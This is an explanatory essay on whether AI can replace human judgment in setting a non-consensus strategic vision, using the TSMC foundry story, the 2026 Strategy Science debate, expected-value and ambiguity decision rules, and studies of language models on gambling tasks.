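# Can AI Replace Human Judgment in Setting a Non-Consensus Strategic Vision?

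## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The idea that a machine might do an executive's job is about as old as the idea that a machine might think. In 1943 the British mathematician Alan Turing visited Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, and met Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a lunch at which the two men compared the artificial brains they hoped to build. Shannon, in the paper's paraphrase, wanted a machine of vast intellectual power. Turing said he wanted "just a mediocre brain", something like the president of AT&T, which could take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and answer the question "Do I buy or sell?"

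The question is whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take over work that rests more on judgment than on analysis, such as deciding what a company should be in ten or twenty years. A trader soon learns whether a choice was right, but a company president making this kind of decision doesn't find out until long after the money is spent. The hardest case is choosing a long-term direction that most informed people think is wrong. It is hard because summing up informed opinion works very well when the dissenter is a crank, but any person or machine that relies on this method will be wrong whenever the dissenter is right.

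Strategy means the few choices that guide an organisation's other choices, have uncertain outcomes and are hard to reverse. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introductory essay to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, lists scholarly definitions that centre on reaching a goal, occupying a valuable position or solving a problem. All involve choosing actions to bring about a desired future, which requires a belief about cause and effect. A strategic vision combines a stated long-term direction with a belief about why that direction will create value.

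A vision is non-consensus when it contradicts what most informed people believe at the time it is chosen. It may be right or wrong. Ambiguity is uncertainty in which nobody knows the probabilities, or even all the possible outcomes. Unlike a roulette player, who knows the odds, a firm pricing a product that has never existed faces ambiguity. Taste is the ability to tell which of many plausible options is worth pursuing when no rule or immediate test can settle the question. For example, a scientist uses taste to choose which of ten reasonable experiments to run.

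### The steps of setting a vision

Setting a vision involves several jobs. Someone notices a problem and frames it, which means deciding what the problem is, which options to consider and what would count as success. Someone generates options, judges them, commits money and people to one, persuades others to join, and revises the plan as results arrive. The founding of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) involved all of these jobs, and its founder described it at length in 2007 in SEMI's *Oral History Interview Morris Chang*.

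Chang had spent three decades in the American chip industry when he moved to Taiwan in 1985 to run a research institute. Within weeks, a government minister told him that Taiwan wanted a semiconductor company and gave him a few days to produce a plan. Chang first took stock of Taiwan's strengths. It had little or none in research, circuit design, sales or intellectual property. Its only potential strength was in manufacturing the wafers from which chips are cut, and he estimated that the institute's technology was still about two and a half generations behind the leaders when the company opened. He therefore asked what sort of company could rely on manufacturing without needing the other strengths. His answer, which he called the "least evil choice", was the "pure-play foundry", a factory that only makes chips designed by other companies. The standard chip company of the time both designed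 and made its chips.

The trouble with Chang's plan for a foundry was, in his words, "Where's the market?" Established makers such as Intel would send work to a foundry only when they ran short of capacity, and would take it back once they had built more, or they would hand over products that were losing money. "Fabless" companies, which design chips and own no factory, hardly existed. People in the industry dismissed the plan, and Philips, the Dutch electronics firm, was the only significant outside investor. Chang thought there could be a market because, at his previous employers, he had watched designers who wanted to start their own firms but could not raise the money for a factory. A foundry might let them start without one, and they would then become its customers.

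He says he "only hoped for it" and does not claim to have foreseen it. TSMC opened in 1987, relied for some years mainly on work left over from the big companies, and lost money in 1987 and 1990. From 1991, the number of fabless firms rose sharply and TSMC grew with them. In the second quarter of 2026, it held a record 72.5 percent of the pure-play foundry market, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

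People tell this story because the bet paid off, and Chang told it two decades afterwards, so it is not evidence that doubted plans tend to succeed. It does show the limit of the sceptics' analysis. They were right about the existing market, which stayed much as they had described for about four years, and Chang accepted their account of it. He disagreed with them about whether the foundry would help create customers who did not yet exist, and no record of earlier foundries could have settled that.

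Analysis covers work that starts from available information and uses methods other people can check. Listing Taiwan's weaknesses and working out what Intel would do with its spare orders were both analysis. So are much of noticing, most of generating options, and the part of judging options that consists of prediction, which means estimating something unknown from available information, usually as a probability. The other part of judging options is judgment in the narrow sense, which means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth. Judgment in the wide sense also includes framing, which means deciding what the problem and the options are. Revision involves both analysis and judgment. Any accountant could have found the 1990 loss in the books, but deciding whether it meant the idea was wrong or merely early took judgment. Commitment and persuasion depend on judgment but also require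 more, since a person can be sure which option is best and still not stake anything on it, or fail to convince an investor.

The introductory essay draws the line in a similar place. It sorts strategic questions by how far they reach past existing data:

- What will happen if present trends continue?
- What will happen if the firm makes a familiar move, such as spending more on marketing?
- What would happen if it made a move that it has never tried but that has worked in a comparable setting, as when Apple, having designed its own phone chips, considered doing the same for laptops?
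- What new account of cause and effect would make some wholly new state of affairs possible, as with Sam Walton's design for Walmart?

The essay gives AI a share of the analysis at every level, from forecasts at the bottom to recombined concepts at the top, and leaves framing and commitment to people. This is the essay's view of current practice and does not prove that the division will last.

The same issue includes a debate with the same title, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). In it, Mari Sako of the University of Oxford uses examinations to show why framing matters so much. Exam candidates are given a problem and rewarded for the right answer, while a professional with a real client has to formulate the problem first. Chang's minister told him to "start a semiconductor company", which left him to formulate nearly all of the problem himself.

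### Quality, autonomy and permission

People who ask whether AI can do strategy may be asking about quality, autonomy or permission. The quality question is whether the system's work is as good as a capable person's. The autonomy question is whether the system could do the whole job, from noticing to revising, with nobody setting it up or filling the gaps. The permission question is whether boards, investors, employees and courts would let it do the job.

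People often treat evidence on one of these as evidence on another. Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan, in his contribution to the debate, cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans from a language model above plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. That is evidence only about quality as investors judge it on paper. The researchers chose the task of producing a business plan, and nobody had to run the resulting company. A system that falls short on autonomy could still change the work a great deal as a complement, which makes a person's own work more valuable, rather than as a substitute, which does the work in the person's place.

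The familiar levels of self-driving, from lane warnings up to full autonomy, mix what a car can do with how much control people give it. The introductory essay separates capability from permission when it discusses strategy. It describes a ladder of delegation on which AI moves from analyst to adviser to manager of a bounded unit to chief executive. Each promotion depends on whether anyone can score the decisions, whether losses have a limit, whether the organisation can define "good", and who answers for mistakes. The essay's model case is algorithmic trading, the field in which Turing's buy-or-sell machine got its authority. Once a trusted measure showed that the machines did better, competition shifted the decisions to them fairly quickly.

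People may let AI do less than it is able to do, or more. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University separates what AI can do from "what we will let it do", and expects people to stay involved in many cases because others want an accountability that only a human can offer. Csaszar worries instead that fluent output will make managers overconfident, so that they make critical decisions without enough thought. Sako argues that even if full automation became feasible, people would still have to decide whether they wanted it. She doubts that many would find an AI strategist morally repugnant, so any objection will have to rest on other grounds.

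### How language models learn

Most of the argument concerns language models, and some of it depends on how developers make them. A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Engineers feed it an enormous body of writing, cut into words and pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that came next, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The training program works through the text, repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to lower the average penalty. Engineers don't write in rules of grammar or facts about the world, but abilities resembling reasoning and abstraction appear to emerge, as Csaszar and colleagues put it, when the model compresses so much text into its parameters.

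A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it to imitate examples of a task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scores can come from an automatic check or from people's preferences between answers, usually through another model trained to imitate those preferences.

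Progress has been uneven largely because some tasks can be checked automatically. Code passes its tests or fails them, and proof-checking software accepts a formal proof or rejects it. Each check takes little effort, so a model can practise these tasks a huge number of times. Strategy has few such checks. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, points out in the debate that both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depend on having good answers to learn from. Past data may supply them for routine choices such as marketing campaigns, but for large decisions where innovation is the goal, she finds it unclear what a correct answer would look like. For example, the same plan of Chang's would have earned a poor mark in 1990 and a good one a few years later.

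By late 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and computers have checked the proofs. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Mathematics and programming are the fields where results are easiest to check, and much of the disagreement is about how far the same ability extends to work that is harder to check.

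### The 2026 debate

The *Strategy Science* debate began as a conference panel in August 2025, with Todd Zenger of the University of Utah moderating. The seven panellists then turned their remarks into essays.

Csaszar says AI can replace human judgment here if scholars build benchmarks that make strategy verifiable enough for an AI system to learn it. He treats strategy as a matter of foresight, meaning predicting which present actions will lead to better outcomes. He thinks limits of memory and attention hold people back in this, and that machines largely escape those limits. He envisions a system in which one model proposes a plan, another critiques it, others simulate competitors and customers, and a search runs through millions of combinations of business model and market. He dismisses the picture of a chief executive asking a chatbot for the next move as a caricature.

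Teppo Felin, also of the University of Utah, says no. He argues that AI learns from correlations across many past cases, whereas a strategist reasons forward about causes, for one particular firm, and often against the consensus. His objections are to the kind of system AI is, so a larger model of the same type would not resolve them. In his view, the non-consensus case is the normal one, because new value tends to lie where informed people disagree.

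The other five take positions between Csaszar's and Felin's. Karim Lakhani of Harvard is closest to Csaszar. He regards most strategy as a recombination of existing knowledge, and he wants to compare AI with fallible executives as they really work, because no perfect reasoner is available. Sako and Hullman lean towards Felin. Both welcome AI's help with search and analysis, but want people to define the problem and the firm's values. James Evans of the University of Chicago objects to how AI usually gives advice. He argues that good management teams keep disagreement alive, and that a system that delivers one polished recommendation may make decisions worse. Chatterji, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, expects AI to take over parts of the strategist's job while the job itself changes.

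None of the seven proposes letting a language model set a company's direction today. Csaszar himself expects people and machines to share the work for the foreseeable future. He and Felin would probably give a firm similar advice for the coming year, but they disagree about whether the human share will keep shrinking as measurement improves or whether some of the work will always need people, however good measurement becomes.

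## Whether judgment reduces to prediction

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard rule for turning forecasts and values into a decision. For each available action, the decision-maker lists the outcomes that might follow, multiplies the probability of each by what it is worth, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected value, and the rule is to choose the action *a* for which it is highest:

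Σ p(s | a) × u(a, s)

The sum is over the outcomes *s*. Here, p(s | a) is the probability of outcome *s* if the decision-maker takes action *a*, and u(a, s) is the payoff, or how much that outcome is worth.

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide this rule between machines and people. Machines supply p, because machine learning has lowered the cost of prediction, and people supply u, which is judgment in the narrow sense. For example, when a bank decides whether to approve a card payment, a model can estimate the chance of fraud, but the bank still has to work out how bad it is to refuse an honest customer compared with paying a thief. Most economic models assume that the decision-maker already knows such payoffs, but Agrawal and his co-authors assume that finding them takes time and effort, and that only people can do it.

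Suppose a firm can launch a safe product that will earn 10 million dollars, or a bold one that will earn 100 million with probability 0.3 and otherwise lose 20 million. The bold product has the higher expected value, at 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 million. The directors then consider that a failure would force the founding family to sell its shares, and they judge failing to be as bad as losing 40 million dollars. The bold product is now worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2 million, so the safe product is the better choice, although the forecast has not changed.

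The break-even probability, the chance of success at which the two products are equally good, has changed. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, defines it generally as the cost of acting wrongly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of wrongly holding back. Launching a bold product that fails leaves the firm 30 worse off than the safe product would have, and passing up one that would have succeeded costs it 90, so the break-even probability is 30/120, or 0.25. When failure costs 40, a failed launch leaves the firm 50 worse off than the safe product would have, and the break-even probability rises to 50/140, or about 0.36. The forecast of 0.3 lies between these two values, so confirming it with a better forecasting system would not settle which product the directors should launch.

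In the basic model of the 2019 chapter, even a perfect forecast has no value without judgment, because a decision-maker who can't tell whether the risky action would turn out better in a given situation chooses the safe one whatever the forecast. Better prediction usually makes judgment more valuable, because people can concentrate on the situation that is coming. The exception is someone who judges so quickly that it is worthwhile to think through every situation in advance. That person gains less from knowing which one will arrive.

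Prediction and judgment are hard to separate because many payoffs depend on forecasts. Whether a failure would force the family to sell is a prediction, and only how much the directors should mind is a question of value. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, describes universities that use AI to choose applicants. The software can learn from past students to predict an applicant's grades, but a university also wants graduates who will be successful, ethical and a credit to it, and nobody knows exactly how grades relate to those goals. Better data on what graduates go on to do would resolve some of this uncertainty, but the rest is about what the university is for.

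### Predicting values from choices

Machines that can predict fraud and grades can perhaps predict values too. In the Justified Posteriors podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb concedes that in principle, "with enough data, you can learn to predict judgment". People would then move up to decisions that the machine could not yet make. Goldfarb credits the idea to Prat's comment, but Prat's published text takes nearly the opposite view, that analysing big data cannot solve the problem of judgment.

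The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People's values show in their choices.
2. A model with enough data can predict people's choices.
3. Therefore, a model with enough data can supply their judgment.

Economists often infer values from choices, and the product example shows how. At a success probability of 0.3, the bold product beats the safe one only if failure costs less than about 28.6. A director's decision to launch it or not therefore shows whether they put the cost below or above that figure. Further decisions at different odds would narrow the range.

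However, the inference works only if the observer knows what the director believed. A director who puts the loss from failure at 20, but thinks the chance of success is only 0.2, values the bold product at 4 and also declines it, so the observer sees the same refusal for a different reason. This matters most for non-consensus bets, where beliefs differ widely. An observer cannot tell from Morris Chang's decision to build a foundry whether he thought success more likely than the sceptics did or minded failure less. The observer could ask such people for their probabilities, but would then be relying on what they say as well as what they choose.

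A deeper objection is that some values may not exist until someone has to choose. The directors may never have considered what family control was worth to them until they had to decide on the bold product, in which case no earlier record contains the answer. The 2019 chapter is close to this view because its decision-makers discover payoffs by thinking about the case in front of them. In the debate by Chatterji and colleagues, Jessica Hullman makes the related point that if a firm refines its goals while it strategises, people have to stay involved to check that the plan still represents them.

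Forming a value is a process with causes, and a close friend can often guess where someone's deliberation will end. The objection therefore makes prediction harder but does not rule it out. However, if the directors have not yet thought about the cost and a machine predicts that they will put it at 40, it is predicting a value they have not yet formed. If they then accept the number and skip the discussion, the machine has helped to set the value it was supposed to predict.

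### How predictable choices are

To test the claim that models can predict individuals, researchers have built "digital twins", language models that are given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) scored such answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. Twins built from rich data about each person averaged 0.748, twins given only demographic information averaged 0.746, and random answers scored 0.629. The models had learned something about how demographic groups respond, but the extra personal detail raised the average by only 0.002, which could be chance.

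*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires from text those people had written. Many models achieved a low average error merely by staying close to the population average. The clearest exception was GPT-4, on some traits. That model is several generations old, so newer ones may do better. Both studies also concern questionnaires, and answering one is very different from choosing a company's direction. Still, the same error would be serious in that setting, because predictions near the average work well for most people but badly for unusual ones, and someone about to make a non-consensus choice is likely to be unusual in some way that matters.

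A choice without precedent is even harder to predict, because there may be no similar choices to learn from. Goldfarb lists several limits on predicting judgment: there may never be enough data, tastes change, and nobody observes what would have happened under the option not taken. Prat adds that people respond to the predictions themselves. Once a university changes how it selects students, applicants change how they present themselves, so the old data no longer describe their behaviour. He concludes that the only way to approach this problem is to model explicitly how people will react.

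People face all these limits too, as one of the podcast's hosts pointed out to Goldfarb. They cope by applying values they have seen in familiar cases to new ones. Someone who knows that a founder has always given up income to keep control can make a decent guess about how that founder would respond to an offer nobody has made before. Goldfarb suspects that language models do something comparable by building a model of the world from their training text, though he says he knows of no rigorous work on the question. For both machines and people, predictions of choice get gradually weaker as precedent becomes scarcer, with no clear point at which they become worthless.

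### What someone would choose and what they should choose

The reductionist argument also omits the step from predicting what a director would do to showing what she should do. A perfect model of her would predict her decisions, including her mistakes. Suppose that on reflection she puts the loss from failure at 20, but in meetings she dreads embarrassment and acts as if it were 40. A model trained on her decisions will learn the 40 and recommend the safe product. By her own considered values, the safe product is worth 10 and the alternative 16, so following that advice leaves the firm 6 worse off.

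A defender of the reduction can answer that the model should predict what she would endorse after calm reflection. This is an improvement, and a machine might even apply her considered values more consistently than she does. But past decisions contain few clear examples of calm reflection, and someone has to decide what counts as one. It could be her view after a night's sleep, after hearing from the staff who would lose their jobs, or after ten years as a director. These conditions can lead to different answers, and choosing among them is itself a judgment about value.

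Companies face a further problem because several people's values count. Goldfarb notes that a firm choosing an AI supplier hands over part of its understanding of what matters, and he advises managers to decide what outcomes they want before they talk to any supplier. He also argues that as long as machines work for people, people will have to specify what they want. This argument gives people a lasting role as the source of the standard, but it does not show that they will always be better than a machine at applying it to a particular case.

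### Whether prediction scales to decisions

Mari Sako and Teppo Felin argue against reducing judgment to prediction on the grounds that machines can't supply the probabilities that matter. Their 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, argues that AI is backward-looking because it relies on past data. They say the most consequential decisions require "counter-to-data" reasoning, in which people reject the evidence they have, form a theory about what could be true, and run experiments to produce new evidence. In their example, Airbnb, investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea that travellers would sleep in strangers' homes, and no data suggested otherwise. The founders believed people would do it if a website could match them efficiently and help strangers trust each other, for instance through ratings, and they set out to produce the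 evidence.

Part of the column is out of date. It argues that AI cannot solve new problems, citing language models that failed at problems with rearranged alphabets and at a riddle about how many sisters Alice's brother has. Those models dated from 2024 or earlier, and their successors have since produced mathematical proofs, which undermines the claim that AI is generally unable to handle novelty. The column's Airbnb example does not depend on that claim.

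In the *Strategy Science* debate, Felipe Csaszar replied to Felin that people, too, learn only from past experience. If that ruled out new ideas, it would rule them out for the Airbnb founders. A stronger reply is that the expected-value rule already covers experiments, since running one is an action like any other. If the firm in the product example could run a trial that reliably showed whether the bold product would succeed, it would launch the bold product in the 30 percent of cases where the trial went well and the safe one otherwise, for an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. Without the trial, its best option is worth 16, so the trial is worth up to 21. A machine that follows the rule would therefore run experiments to go beyond its data whenever the new evidence was worth more than it cost.

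The rule can also describe the disagreement over Airbnb. The sceptics were estimating the chance that people would rent rooms from strangers as things stood, while the founders were estimating the chance that people would do so on a site designed to create trust. Both could have been right, because their estimates were for different actions. This answers the claim that going against the data lies outside prediction altogether, but it doesn't explain how someone came up with the rating system, which had to happen before anyone could estimate the chance that it would work.

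### The economists' later work

Since 2025, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have mostly treated AI as a complement to judgment, but they have become less definite about where judgment ends. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment* (2025), they list strategic planning among the fields where judgment is so valuable that AI will make experts more productive. They add that more sophisticated AI may change which forms of judgment remain scarce.

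In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) separate two skills. Payoff judgment is knowing which action to take in a given situation, and opportunity judgment is noticing a chance to start or improve something, such as thinking of a rating system. In their model, better tools always raise the value of opportunity judgment because they make each chance noticed easier to act on. But to automate a task fully, a firm has to fix the judgment in advance, and they assume that fixed judgment misses some of what a person on the spot would catch.

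Small losses of this kind add up. If a person notices the next improvement 80 percent of the time, and work stops at the first failure to notice one, the person will make four improvements on average. An automated system that is 90 percent as good at noticing them will succeed 72 percent of the time and make about 2.6. The paper concludes that better tools may make full automation less attractive, and cites strategic planning as a field moving towards partnership between people and AI. That conclusion depends on people remaining better at noticing opportunities, which is an untested assumption in the model. An AI agent that revises its plan as it works may lose much less than a system with fixed rules.

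Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, also starts from the assumption that AI is strong where data are rich and less credible where judgment dominates. He calls this assumption a caricature and the paper a thought experiment, and he notes that the trio's earlier account of AI as cheap prediction does not specifically address how strategy is formed. Goldfarb comes closest to the view that judgment reduces to prediction. He admits he did not foresee how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. He describes an executive at a large healthcare organisation who hears more than 20 sales pitches for AI tools a week and picks one or two, using his knowledge of what colleagues will accept and who has the power to resist. Goldfarb thinks an AI could do this in principle but is a long way from doing it in practice.

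The trio's division of labour also fits language models less well than it fits a fraud detector. In his 2026 paper, Gans argues that developers should normally train a system to give calibrated probabilities and let users apply their own values afterwards. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) recommends the same order. A system is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time. Suppose developers instead train a cautious forecaster by penalising it twice as heavily for errors about products that fail. By Gans's formula, it will report a true probability of 0.3 as about 0.18. Directors who take that figure at face value and apply their own cost of failure, 20, will count caution twice, value the bold product at about 1 and reject it.

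As an exception, Gans allows that users who find it hard to apply the decision rule themselves may do better with a system that has the preferences built in. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) likewise finds that the most accurate system is generally not the most useful, because a system's value depends on how people combine its answers with their own checks. Language models already have preferences built in, since developers train them on people's ratings of their answers. Gans shows that this helps when the ratings capture what users want, and can magnify the error when they do not. A board that asks such a model which product to launch may therefore get an answer that mixes a forecast with somebody else's values, and have no easy way to separate them.

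### What the rule takes as given

Judgment reduces to prediction once people have settled the options, outcomes and payoffs. For example, a bank that has set the cost of each kind of error can turn those costs into one break-even probability and let a machine apply it to millions of payments. People then only have to check that the costs are still right. Better forecasts can only help, because a decision-maker who can act on new information never expects to be worse off for having it. If a strategic choice were this well specified, whether to leave it to a machine would depend only on whether the machine forecast better than the directors.

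The directors in the product example had two products to compare, two possible outcomes for the bold one, a probability for each outcome and a single measure of value. Chang started with none of these. He had to think of the foundry and decide what would count as success for a company that a government wanted for its country and that Philips was backing as an investor. The expected-value rule can rank options once all of this is settled, but it doesn't provide a way to come up with these inputs.

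## Deciding when the uncertainty cannot be resolved first

A fire insurer has nearly all the information that the expected-value rule requires. It can count past fires among thousands of similar houses, forecast next year's claims and set its premiums to match. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight called measurable uncertainty of this kind "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for what nobody can measure. He thought the difference explained profit. Firms can insure against risk, but competition does not price unmeasurable uncertainty accurately, so people willing to bear it can profit.

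The odds may be unknown even when everyone agrees on what could happen. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a mystery urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red from the 50–50 urn than from the mystery urn, and the same goes for black. If probabilities guided them, they would have to think red and black were each less than 50 percent likely in the mystery urn, which is impossible because the two chances add up to 100 percent. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, and that no set of probabilities can account for their choices. A defender of the expected-value rule would answer that someone who knows nothing about the mix should treat the colours as equally likely and not care which urn they bet on.

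Sometimes nobody can even list the possible outcomes. In 1985, a publisher of road atlases could have planned for higher paper prices, cheaper rivals and fewer drivers, but probably not for a phone that reads out directions. Standard theory assumes that decision-makers start with a complete and correct list of the possible states of the world. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) argues that this assumption generally fails where new things keep appearing, and that people then have to revise or replace their earlier theories. The publisher could have added "something else" to the list and guessed its probability, but could not have worked out what an atlas would be worth in that case.

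A choice can also stay open when the facts are clear, because the merits of the options do not fit on one scale. Suppose the owners of a local newspaper can keep it independent or sell it to a national chain that would pay for far more reporting. They know how each choice would turn out, and they think neither is better. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly higher offer from the chain would settle the matter, but the owners may find that it doesn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes from cases like this that options can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither better nor equal. In her view, a person can still choose by committing to one, and the commitment itself gives them more reason to pursue it. Other philosophers think that one option is better but the owners don't know which, or that "better" is too vague to give an answer. A well-informed machine might help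 the owners if they simply don't know which option is better, but more information would not settle a choice between options that are on a par.

### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a battery maker is considering a new kind of battery that has no market yet. It can keep making its present product (A), build a full-scale factory (B) or build a small plant that it could expand (C). The directors agree on what each option would earn in three scenarios, in millions of dollars, but have no idea how likely each scenario is.

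| Option | Market takes off | Market grows slowly | Market never appears | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: present product | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 130 |
| B: factory | 160 | 10 | −50 | 40 | −50 | 80 |
| C: small plant | 90 | 20 | 0 | 36.7 | 0 | 70 |

Directors who use equal weighting treat the scenarios as equally likely and choose the option with the highest average, which is B. Those who use maximin choose the option whose worst result is best, which is A. Those who use minimax regret work out how far each option falls short of the best one available in each scenario. If the market takes off, A earns 30 when the factory would have earned 160, a regret of 130. If the market never appears, the factory loses 50 when A would have earned 30, a regret of 80. The small plant never falls more than 70 short, so they choose C because its maximum regret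 is the smallest.

A rough forecast does not settle the matter. Suppose the directors estimate the chance that the market takes off and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two scenarios. By expected value, A is best if that chance is below 25 percent, C if it is between 25 and 30 percent, and B if it is above 30 percent. A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change which of the three options is best, and no one can forecast a market that does not exist with that precision.

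A laptop can apply all three rules instantly, but nothing in the table favours one rule over another. Each has a known weakness. A board that followed maximin would turn down the factory even if a booming market would bring in ten billion dollars, because the worst result would still be a loss of 50 million. Even so, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* describes maximin as tempting when people can imagine bad outcomes but cannot give their probabilities. Equal weighting assigns each scenario a one-in-three chance, although the directors do not know the probabilities. Minimax regret makes their choice depend on options they reject.

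A computer could test the rules on thousands of past decisions and keep the one that earned the most on average. This would suit a retailer that opens dozens of shops a year and can absorb a few failures. But earning the most on average is itself a standard, and a company that would not survive one bad result may have good reason to reject it. A machine can pick a rule, and a language model will usually recommend an option when asked, but the calculation does not justify the choice, whether a machine or a person makes it. People settle on a rule by considering things such as what they owe to creditors and employees, or simply by temperament.

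### Drawing up the table

Somebody also has to choose the rows and columns, and that choice can change the answer. Suppose an analyst splits the column where the market never appears into two, one where the technology fails and one where buyers are not interested, and leaves the payoffs the same. Under equal weighting, the averages become 30 for A, 17.5 for B and 27.5 for C, so the choice moves from the factory to the present product, although nobody has learned anything about batteries.

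Adding an option to the table can also change the choice. Suppose a director proposes option D, borrowing to build two factories, which would earn 200 if the market took off and lose 60 otherwise. None of the rules picks D in the original three scenarios. But D raises the best possible result in a booming market to 200, which increases the small plant's largest regret from 70 to 110. The single factory's largest regret stays at 80 and D's is 90, so minimax regret now picks the single factory.

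This is problem framing, and Mari Sako argues in the debate by Chatterji and colleagues that strategy starts with it. Strategists, like doctors and lawyers, diagnose a situation, reason about it and act on it, but they must first ask what the project is about and what they want to achieve. Felipe Csaszar argues that AI improves how firms represent problems, search for options and combine opinions, but Sako objects that he skips the question of which problem they are trying to solve. She also thinks competitive advantage comes from framing, because any firm can buy the same AI but each formulates its problem in its own way.

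One reply is that models can propose frames too. Jessica Hullman, who shares many of Sako's doubts, says language models are useful for pointing out gaps in vague problem definitions. In *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, Weiser and von Krogh go further and argue that AI can help people set agendas, formulate problems and find creative alternatives when the uncertainty is deep. A model might well suggest that the battery maker license the technology, or reconsider whether to be a manufacturer at all. Sako accepts that AI could suggest problems and options, but says people must choose among them, and that the right choice depends on who is choosing.

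That concession moves the argument from inventing frames to selecting them. The battery maker's owners might reject a profitable licensing plan because they want to run a factory in their home town, and no model could account for this unless they told it or it could infer it from their past. Still, people are not reliably good at framing. Morris Chang thought of a pure foundry in the 1980s, but most chip executives did not. The evidence on whether models can detect what a frame leaves out is mixed. Hullman cites a 2025 benchmark on which models were surprisingly poor at spotting missing information, although good at finding a detail buried in a long text. Newer models may do better.

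### Whether anyone can compute the future

Some management scholars think the difficulty goes deeper than framing. In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) argue that entrepreneurs face four linked problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. Roughly, people don't know enough, events could go more than one way, people create new things, and rivals react to one another. The article identifies areas where these problems make the future "computationally irreducible" and so limit what AI can do. A process is computationally irreducible if the quickest way to learn its result is to let it run. For example, if two battery makers use AI to predict each other's plans, each company's prediction may change the plan the other is trying to predict.

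In the debate, Karim Lakhani gives the usual answer that people face the same limits. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49 percent of the problems they were looking for and had a false-positive rate of about 31 percent. The study shows that experts are fallible, but it does not show who would better judge the battery maker's market. The dentists were examining teeth that were already either decayed or not, while that market does not yet exist.

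Knight's theory helps show which limits people and machines share. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024) reviewed his published and unpublished writings in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* and concluded that his "true uncertainty" has three parts. The first is real indeterminism, meaning that the future is not yet settled. It limits everyone equally, because even a founder's intuition can't detect a fact that does not exist. The second is partial knowledge, which varies. A model may have read every patent on batteries, while a sales director may have heard over dinner that a big customer is unhappy with its supplier. The third is subjective belief, which also varies, so two well-informed people can look at the same market and make opposite bets.

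The argument from uncomputable futures is therefore a good reason to distrust precise long-range forecasts, whoever makes them, but a weak reason to prefer people to machines. Its defenders can reply that entrepreneurs don't need to forecast a future they are helping to make. The 2024 article quotes the view that when entrepreneurs' own actions form an opportunity, the information about it "does not yet exist", so nobody can collect it in advance. TSMC, for example, helped to create the customers it needed. But an AI agent with a budget could also experiment, if a board allowed it to, by opening a pilot plant and seeing who placed orders.

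### Experiments with gambles and changing rules

Psychologists have long used simple games to study how people choose under uncertainty, and researchers now give the same games to language models. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, 120 for each of three games. The people were recruited at two universities in Xi'an, China, and were 19 on average. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all now well behind the best.

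The game closest to ambiguity was the Iowa Gambling Task. Players drew 80 cards from four decks without knowing what the decks paid. Two decks gave large rewards, but their heavy penalties made them worse in the long run than the other two, which gave smaller rewards. All five models beat the human players. Memory may explain part of the gap, because the models received a record of their earlier choices and results at every turn.

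In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players knew the odds. They saw ten red and blue boxes, guessed which colour hid a coin and staked between 5 and 95 percent of their points on the guess. The models nearly always chose the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was 6 to 4. But people adjusted their stakes to the odds much more than the models did, betting little at 6 to 4 and much more at 9 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90 percent whatever the odds and scored highest. Gemini, which usually staked under 30 percent, scored below the people.

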